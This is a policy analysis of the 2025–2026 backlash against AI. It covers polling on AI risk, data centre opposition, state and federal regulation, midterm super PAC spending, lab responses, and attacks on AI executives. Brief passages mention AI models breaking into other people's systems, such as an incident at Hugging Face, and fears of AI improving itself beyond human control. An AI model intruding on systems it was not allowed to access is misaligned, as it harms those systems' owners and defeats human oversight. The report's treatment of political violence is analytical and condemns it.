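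Opponents can also offer a compromise. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter safety rules, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them without any AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety requirements and help for workers. Voters persuaded that AI is dangerous may still accept a much milder remedy than the campaign wanted.

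Voters also take cues from their own party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center thought the public was still waiting to see what politicians would do about AI. A Republican who takes a warning seriously in an experiment may dismiss it after hearing President Trump call it negative. If Republican leaders endorsed the warning, party loyalty could make it more persuasive than it was in the experiment.

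Effects also fade. In 2006 Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised where and when television advertisements for the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, ran during his re-election campaign. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. Campaigners can repeat a message, though, and a series of real incidents might sustain worry about AI without their help. Months of repetition could even have a larger effect than a single reading, but a half-hour experiment can't measure that.

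Finally, a message cannot persuade people who already agree with it. Among the matched attendees at Harvard, 93% thought before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% thought so afterwards. Similarly, most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, which limits how many more can be persuaded.

### Changing minds or raising salience

Campaigners therefore have more to gain from raising AI's salience, meaning how much it influences the way people vote or act. A message can lead people to choose candidates based on their views about AI without changing those views, whereas a 0.28-point shift in a rating of extinction risk can leave votes unchanged. Engagious found that its participants supported all six policies it tested, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. More fear would add little support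 for those policies, but it might make people insist on them.

People do not necessarily act on the subjects that worry them most. Participants in focus groups run for the Seismic Foundation cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes research by Armin Granulo and two colleagues, who found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers makes people engage less in politics and see democracy as less legitimate. People who think the outcome is already decided have little reason to campaign. Granulo suggests telling them that AI's future is still open to democratic choice.

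Naming political enemies may also backfire. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a polarising issue. They concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. One plausible reason is that some supporters leave a cause once it appears to belong to the other party. This would be a particular problem for the alliance against superintelligence, which needs the followers of both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

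## Whether the backlash has changed policy

Before public opinion can bind AI companies, enough people have to care about the subject that it affects how they vote or act. Politicians then have to make time for it, a legislature or an executive has to adopt a measure, and officials have to enforce it. A popular cause can stall at any of these stages. Large majorities of Americans have long supported background checks for every gun sale, for example, but Congress has never required them.

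A campaign for a measure may not have caused it to pass. It is more likely to have done so if it came first, the measure deals with what the campaigners complained about, and the officials who adopted it gave the same reasons. By these criteria, anger about data centres has changed a good deal of local policy, while fear of superintelligence has led to many proposals but few rules.

### Getting officials to pay attention

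Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021 they sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank behind the email. Each type of email had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about America's rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar.

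Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control group, and expert information by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had responded, the figures for the other groups would have been 134 and 128. The study concludes that stories work as well as expert information, but no better. Legislators also responded equally to the ethical and economic versions, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

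So a campaigner with a vivid case can probably get legislators' attention, but a legislator who attends a webinar may still vote against the bill. None of the emails in the experiment accused anyone of betrayal, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error for the change is about six points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT and the letter asking for a six-month pause both came out between the two surveys, and the study cannot separate their effects. But 83% of the officials expected more surveillance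 and 69% expected more misinformation, so they had reasons other than extinction to want regulation.

Of them, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Within three years, councils across the country were deciding whether to let AI companies build in their areas.

### Data centres

Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition, counted 48 American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives their total value as $156 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The average value of a disrupted project fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which suggests that opposition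 had spread to smaller sites. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes, though. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that another research firm, Sightline Climate, was tracking only nine cancelled projects. Sightline also expected 30% to 50% of the projects planned for 2026 to open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited power supplies, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the reasons for delays. Some of the projects in Data Center Watch's totals would probably have been late even without protests.

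Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. On 14 July New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. S&P Global reports that legislators in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction by then, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another. That month a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre project beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, after protests and lawsuits.

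*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states in the November midterms. These places were not typical, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where people have already organised. The result is still remarkable, and it changed the rules.

Most of these voters seem to have been thinking about their own towns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists their concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, asked who pays when a utility upgrades its equipment for a data centre and answered, "It doesn't go to the developer." People would have the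 same complaints about data centres that weren't used for AI.

Some of the campaigns also involved a charge of betrayal. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, accused politicians of failing their constituents, a much older charge than betraying humanity. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), he said rural Texans understood that the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres.

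None of this has visibly slowed the industry as a whole. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, nearly 25% more than a year earlier. Customers had already leased 80% of it. The figure might have been higher without the protests, but there is little sign yet that local bans are delaying superintelligence.

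### Who gets to regulate AI

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority.

The vote was a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted the ban on state AI regulation, but the movement against superintelligence deserves little credit. It came before the call to prohibit superintelligence and most of the data centre protests. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, was worried about state laws that protect children online and stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. Many Republican governors did not want Washington to take away their powers.

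*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers later attempts.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
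| November 2025 | Similar language in Congress | Congress did not adopt it |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from them | In force, but no court has ruled on whether a state law must give way |
| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation to Congress |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that laws like Colorado's may conflict with federal rules | A proposal |
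| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill by a Republican and a Democrat | Not passed, and its authors are changing it |

None of these has become a statute after a year and a half of attempts. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws by executive order.

A lawsuit can affect policy before a judge rules on it. Colorado, a Democratic state, passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and while polls were turning against AI, the governor signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only cause, since legislators had already postponed the original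 law in 2025.

Other states have made rules about the most dangerous systems. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. These are the American laws closest to what people who fear superintelligence want, although neither stops a company from building it.

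Public anger doesn't explain the state laws on frontier AI well. California's law grew out of a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and a report he then commissioned from academics. Legislators have also worked rather privately to spread such laws. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democrats from different states share bill language and compare notes on lobbyists. Fear of catastrophe influenced these laws mainly through a few legislators and specialists who had worried about the subject for years.

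Legislators have found it easier to act when there are identifiable victims. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots after families blamed the products for their teenage children's suicides. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about killing themselves, and the case for it does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

The FRONTIER Act could undo some of this. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. California and New York regulate much the same things. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an earlier draft by the same two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A safety group thought that draft did too little about advanced AI. On 19 November, about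 two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary that called instead for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. The election result probably explains the timing better than any change in how people talked about AI.

### Proposals to control superintelligence

In September 2026 Congress was under more pressure to act on AI than ever. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had introduced dozens of bills. But the House was about to break for the election campaign until early November, which left hardly any time to pass them. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the break until the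 House had passed some safeguards.

Congress has passed neither of Bernie Sanders's two best-known AI bills, the moratorium on data centres that he proposed with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March and the ban on superintelligence that he and Greg Casar unveiled in September. Both lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

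The ban would also be hard to apply. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already exceed human ability at many tasks, so a court would have to decide at how many tasks a system must outperform humans before the ban applies. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the second criterion.

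Governors moved faster than Congress. On 18 September, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later, Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. Given the timing, the uproar probably prompted both actions, or at least hastened them. But the California law already existed, and Fortune points out that possible 2028 presidential candidates were all hurrying to show that they took AI seriously.

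The Trump administration had already gone further than its language suggested. An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called this a licensing system in practice. In November the framework was still in place, and officials were refusing to release information about it.

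This use of export controls is the closest the United States has come to controlling frontier AI, and the backlash may have contributed a little. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists had asked the president to require government approval of powerful models before release. But export controls exist to protect national security, and the government seems to have acted more out of worry about what the models could do in the wrong hands than in response to voters. The public can't easily check this because the process is mostly secret.

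In Britain, fear of superintelligence clearly influenced a speech by Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November, but it has not yet given any British company a new duty. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

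### Money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the next Congress through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

The money came mostly from two rival networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the politicians who push them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also gave large sums. The rival network, Public First, favours stricter rules and gets much of its support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public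 First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

More than 40% of the two networks' primary spending was for or against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for the Democratic nomination in a New York district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

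After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

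The biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Kansas, a smaller pro-AI group paid for an advertisement warning that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit", and the candidate the group backed also lost.

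The election results are weak evidence that voters punished the AI industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. But about $170 million of that money came from crypto, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Democrats also did very well in general that year, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. These included some whom Public First had backed because they favoured stronger rules, and who should have done better than the others if voters had been choosing mainly on AI.

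Accounts of the election differ on how much AI mattered. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win, while *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue. Both can be right, since an issue that ranks near the bottom nationally can still decide a close race in a county with a proposed data centre. To measure AI's effect, an analyst would have to compare candidates who campaigned on it with similar candidates in the same party who did not.

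The winners' promises are mostly about data centres too. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants to end a state tax exemption for them that may cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. These are still pledges, but both politicians will soon be in office.

### What changed at the labs

Public anger has had its clearest effect on companies over electricity bills, a simple complaint with a lot of money at stake. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and Anthropic made a similar promise the next month. Both promises came after protests and addressed the protesters' complaint.

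The labs' language about superintelligence has also changed. In January Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by September he was asking for one. Later that month, Barrett reports, technology executives urged the United Nations to act. A few employees went further and endorsed Sanders's ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

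Much of this began before the uproar. Lab employees had asked in July for help with a possible slowdown, and OpenAI's chief scientist published his warning two days before Coxon resigned. Amodei cited the speed of AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face, not public opinion. The companies' White House accord in September included a promise to keep models from breaking into other people's systems, which looks like a response to that summer's incidents. Coxon's thread probably had less effect on what executives believed than on when they spoke and how many people listened.

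AI companies' conduct has changed less than their language. Anthropic now offers outside evaluators more access and has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. But in February 2026, just as opinion was souring, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and no frontier lab has stopped trying to build more capable AI. OpenAI's position is especially awkward because Altman asked the Security Council for international oversight while Brockman, the company's president, was helping to pay for a campaign against state rules. Brockman gave his own money, but legislators could reasonably take that into account when deciding whether to believe the company.

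### Has the charge of betrayal produced any law?

None of the state laws or federal proposals described here treats AI builders as traitors to humanity. Legislators who wanted to punish them would have to define a prohibited act, such as training a model above a certain size, and a court would then decide whether the builders had done it, regardless of their loyalties. Sanders's bill works this way. It would imprison someone who built a superintelligence whether they did so out of love for humanity or because they wanted to see humanity replaced.

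A policy that followed from the charge of betrayal would address people's loyalties. Dan Hendrycks proposed something similar when he suggested that the government block utilitarian influence in the labs. None of these measures contains such a rule, and in the United States it would face serious objections under the First Amendment, which protects people's beliefs.

The charge may still help at the earlier stages by bringing people to meetings or persuading them to donate. But the most successful campaigns, those against data centres, did not use it. Even Sanders, who often attacks "oligarchs", justified his ban on superintelligence mainly by citing the break-ins.

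Officials have accused an AI company of betrayal while acting against it at least once, when Pete Hegseth had the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The alleged betrayal was of the nation, not humanity. The dispute was over contract terms, so he might have made the designation without the accusation. The judge who struck it down found that he was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism, which suggests that the accusation was more than rhetoric, although an appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in a parallel case.

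## Whether accusations of betrayal lead to violence

The charge of betrayal has not changed any law, but it could still lead someone to attack the people accused. Since late 2025 people have attacked or seriously threatened AI companies, their staff, and the officials and facilities involved in data centres. Fear of human extinction was the stated motive in very few of these cases.

### Attacks and threats since 2025

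| Date | Target | Apparent motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI staff in San Francisco | Superintelligence | OpenAI locked down its offices; nobody was hurt |
| 6 April 2026 | Home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor | A local data centre | 13 shots at the front door; nobody was hurt |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Extinction | A small fire and no injuries; attempted murder and federal charges, with a not guilty plea |
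| 12 April 2026 | Altman's home | Unknown | Police arrested two people over shots from a car |
| 15 April 2026 | An Anthropic executive | Unclear | A man got into the lobby and said the executive would be killed; no arrest |
| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | A personal claim of theft | A job applicant allegedly posted a threat of violence |
| 21 June 2026 | Arizona substation supplying a data centre | None stated | Arson, burglary and weapons charges; trial due in March 2027 |
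| September 2026 | Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Hostility to data centres, judging by graffiti | Broken windows; police questioned one woman and released her |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's headquarters | Frustration with a chatbot, apparently as a joke | Police searched a man's home in South Korea |

The attack on Altman is the clearest case of violence motivated by fear of extinction. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's evidence against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Police found him with a document that named Altman as his target, encouraged attacks on other AI executives and discussed "our impending extinction". None of the passages the FBI quoted calls Altman a traitor. But the document included a letter telling Altman to "redeem yourself" if he survived, so Moreno-Gama seems to have considered him guilty as well as dangerous.

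An FBI official called the Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's CEO "planned, targeted and extremely serious" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The federal charges against the accused man carry up to 20 years in prison for trying to destroy property and up to 10 for possessing the weapon. Prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him.

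His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If the lawyer is right, psychosis may explain why he acted when many others with the same fear of extinction did not, though the fear may explain his choice of target.

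The scare at OpenAI in November 2025 began inside StopAI, the group that wants a permanent ban. The group said that one of its founders had assaulted another member who refused to give him money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared that the founder might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

Gibson's case was about a data centre he had backed in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the gunfire woke him and his eight-year-old son, and that someone had left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", according to Indiana Public Radio's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026). Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026)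 reports that he still supported the data centre.

Gliha and Freeman (2026) found in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that other local officials have also received threats. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in tears after death threats over a data centre, though it relies on a social media post. These officials are easier to reach than Altman and have much less protection.

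Most of the remaining cases provide little evidence about the role of ideas. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the two people arrested over the second incident at Altman's home were targeting him. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that the man in Anthropic's lobby told a guard he needed to warn somebody, so he may have been reporting a real or imagined threat rather than making one. Prosecutors in the substation case have accused a 23-year-old man of causing an explosion that badly burned him, but Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) gives no motive. People have attacked substations for reasons other than hatred of AI, though a data centre's power supply is an obvious target for someone who hates it.

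The Montreal vandals were probably not thinking about who was betraying humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the institute whose windows they broke, is one of the best-known scientists calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, describes the damage as a microcosm of popular feeling against AI, but police believe only about ten people were involved.

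The list contains one attack whose documented motive was the risk of human extinction and one feared attack by a former campaigner against superintelligence. No attacker is known to have called an AI builder a traitor to the species. The list is probably incomplete, because Ellis and colleagues found records of several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies have good reasons not to disclose others.

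### How an accusation could become a justification

Most legal systems allow people to use force, when necessary, against someone who is about to kill others. A person who believes that an AI executive is about to kill everyone may conclude that the same principle justifies harming the executive. The charge of betrayal strengthens this reasoning, because it implies that the executive knows what he is doing and that there is no point in trying to persuade him.

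Accusations of betrayal have led to violence in politics. Before Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin was assassinated in 1995, opponents of his agreements with the Palestinians called him a traitor. A few rabbis discussed whether he fell under the "law of the pursuer", a Jewish legal principle that permits killing a person who is pursuing someone else with intent to kill. The assassin later used that principle to justify the murder. In 2016 the man who murdered the British MP Jo Cox gave his name in court as "death to traitors, freedom for Britain".

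In both cases, a killer used the language of treachery as a justification, but we can't infer from them how often such language leads to killing. People call politicians traitors every day, and almost nobody attacks them.

Defence of others does not justify violence against AI executives, because it covers only an immediate threat that nothing else can stop, and opponents of superintelligence can still vote, lobby, sue and march. Harming one executive would not remove the danger either, since the company would appoint another and its rivals would carry on. It would probably turn the public against everyone who had warned about the technology. But someone inclined to violence may not examine the argument this carefully.

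It is also hard to separate the effect of calling an AI executive a traitor from the effect of saying that AI could kill everyone, since the second claim already makes the executive look like a deadly threat. AI companies make that claim themselves. Fortune (2026) argued a few days after the attack on Altman that the labs had fuelled hostility by promoting their own technology as dangerous. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) instead blamed the habit of describing AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can make people desperate. That is plausible, because people who think they can't stop AI legally have lost a strong reason to obey the law.

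### Research on threatening language

Nobody seems to have tested whether calling AI builders traitors increases support for attacking them, so the evidence comes from other kinds of politics. In 2014 the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe published an experiment in which people read political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. A message can therefore affect a few people already inclined to violence even if it is harmless to nearly everyone else who reads it.

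Dehumanising language, such as comparing people to vermin, may work differently from accusations of betrayal. In experiments by Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, such language made participants more willing to harm strangers for money but not more willing to harm them as punishment for immoral behaviour. People who punish someone usually want that person to understand why. Calling executives traitors treats them as fully human and fully to blame, because betrayal is deliberate. Research on dehumanisation is therefore of little help in judging how dangerous the charge is.

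The largest measured effect of language on violence comes from the 1994 Rwandan genocide. A radio station broadcast propaganda against the Tutsi minority and encouraged listeners to kill them. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good reception to villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10% of the participation in the violence to the broadcasts. The station had government backing, and militias were already killing people. Neither condition applies to a post on X about Anthropic, so the same effect is very unlikely in California. But the study shows that words can cause violence when people with power organise it.

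Exaggerating how violent other people are can also do harm. In studies of 4,741 Americans, Joseph Mernyk and his colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245% to 442%. Telling them the real figures reduced their own support for violence by 34%. If AI companies and their critics respond in the same way, stories that present ten vandals as representative of the public could make both sides more hostile.

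### What people say about violence

The most relevant polling concerns the murder of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In an Emerson College poll in December 2024, 17% of voters called the killer's actions acceptable, but 41% of those under 30 did. According to The Week's *AI*, Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of the murder.

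Poll estimates of support for political violence vary greatly with the wording of the question. In the autumn of 2025, YouGov found that 11% of Americans thought violence could sometimes be justified to achieve political goals. Within weeks, a Marist poll found that 30% agreed Americans "may have to resort to violence" to get the country back on track. Respondents could agree with the Marist statement because they expected violence, even if they didn't want it.

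Sean Westwood and three colleagues ran four experiments with 4,904 people to test how much of the apparent support for partisan violence was real. The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%. Inattentive people, who answer almost at random, had inflated those estimates, as had vague questions that left people to decide what counted as violence. When the researchers described specific acts and accounted for inattentive people, the median fell to 2.9%. Nearly everyone wanted the police to charge the attackers, including many who had said the violence was justified.

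Even 2.9% of American adults would be almost eight million people, far more than ever attack anyone. It is easy to approve of violence in a survey, and most people who do so would never commit it.

### A common belief and a rare act

Quinnipiac's finding that 38% of Americans are very concerned about AI threatening human survival amounts to about 100 million adults. Suppose that only half of them hold the fear firmly, and that five of those attack somebody in a given year, which is more than the number of known cases. The chance that any one believer will attack is then:

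5 ÷ 50,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

The police therefore learn almost nothing about whether a person is dangerous from knowing that the person fears extinction. Even an impossibly accurate screening test would not help much. If it identified 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would catch all five in most years, along with about 500,000 harmless people. Each person flagged would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker.

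But a belief can cause attacks even if it doesn't help identify attackers. Suppose that accusations of betrayal made believers ten times more likely to act. Attacks would rise from five a year to 50, which would be a disaster for the people working at a handful of companies, yet 49,999,950 of the 50 million believers would still do nothing. An experiment with 5,000 participants could not detect the change, because the expected number of attackers among them would rise only from 0.0005 to 0.005.

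Opposition to abortion is a decades-long example of this. Tens of millions of Americans believe abortion kills children, which gives them much the same reason to see doctors as a deadly threat. The overwhelming majority have never hurt anyone, but the National Abortion Federation has counted 11 murders and about 200 arson attacks since 1977. In response, clinics have installed bulletproof glass and some doctors have worn protective vests. AI companies could face a similar problem even if almost all their opponents remained peaceful.

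The attack on Altman in spring 2026 came five months before Jacob Coxon's September thread brought accusations against AI builders to a very large audience. No comparable attack on an AI executive is known to have occurred in the three months after the thread. This is some evidence that harsh accusations do not quickly and reliably lead to violence, but it is weak because three months is a short time and executives have better security than they had in the spring.

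### How campaigners and companies responded

StopAI expelled the founder whose behaviour alarmed its members, kept him from its money and told the police that AI developers might be in danger. His fellow activists noticed the problem first, and they might have been slower to report it if they had expected the police to treat all of them as suspects. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful and lawful. In Indianapolis, community groups across the political spectrum condemned the shooting at Gibson's home, according to WHMI.

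Some campaigners break the law without hurting anyone. On the day Anthropic went public in November, more than 100 people protested outside its offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Police arrested four for blocking the entrance (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). These arrests are not evidence of rising violence, since people who block a doorway and wait for the police are trying to persuade the public.

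When organised groups condemn violence, they may not deter a lone attacker who never belonged to one. They probably have more influence on what their ordinary members consider acceptable.

The companies have responded mainly with security measures. Ellis and colleagues report that technology executives are reconsidering their personal protection and how they talk about their products. In the South Korean case, Anthropic reportedly told the FBI about a user's conversation with Claude (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*, 2026). The man had apparently been joking after the chatbot's answers annoyed him (Digital Journal, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). A company has good reason to report an explicit threat to blow up its offices, but the case shows that a false alarm can lead to a police raid on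 someone's home.

Watching people because of their opinions is harder to defend. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on such a system in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. As with screening believers, nearly everyone a company monitored for opposing AI would be harmless. Some would stop speaking out if they knew the company was watching. Threats, stalking and attempts to obtain home addresses are much better warning signs than a person's views on superintelligence.

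Blaming speech for violence could silence useful warnings. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio protects even speech that advocates lawbreaking, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Calling an executive a traitor falls well short of that standard. If warnings of extinction counted as incitement, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei would be among the first to fall silent, because their estimates of the risk are at least as frightening as anything on protesters' signs. The public would lose information it can't easily get elsewhere, because labs work with new models weeks before anyone outside sees them, according to Axios.

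Campaigners can choose their words with the few readers who might turn violent in mind. They have to mention extinction to warn people about it, but they can leave out the word "traitor" without losing any information about the risk. They can also criticise a company's actions without publishing where its staff live, and say plainly that killing an executive would be murder and would not stop the race to build superintelligence.
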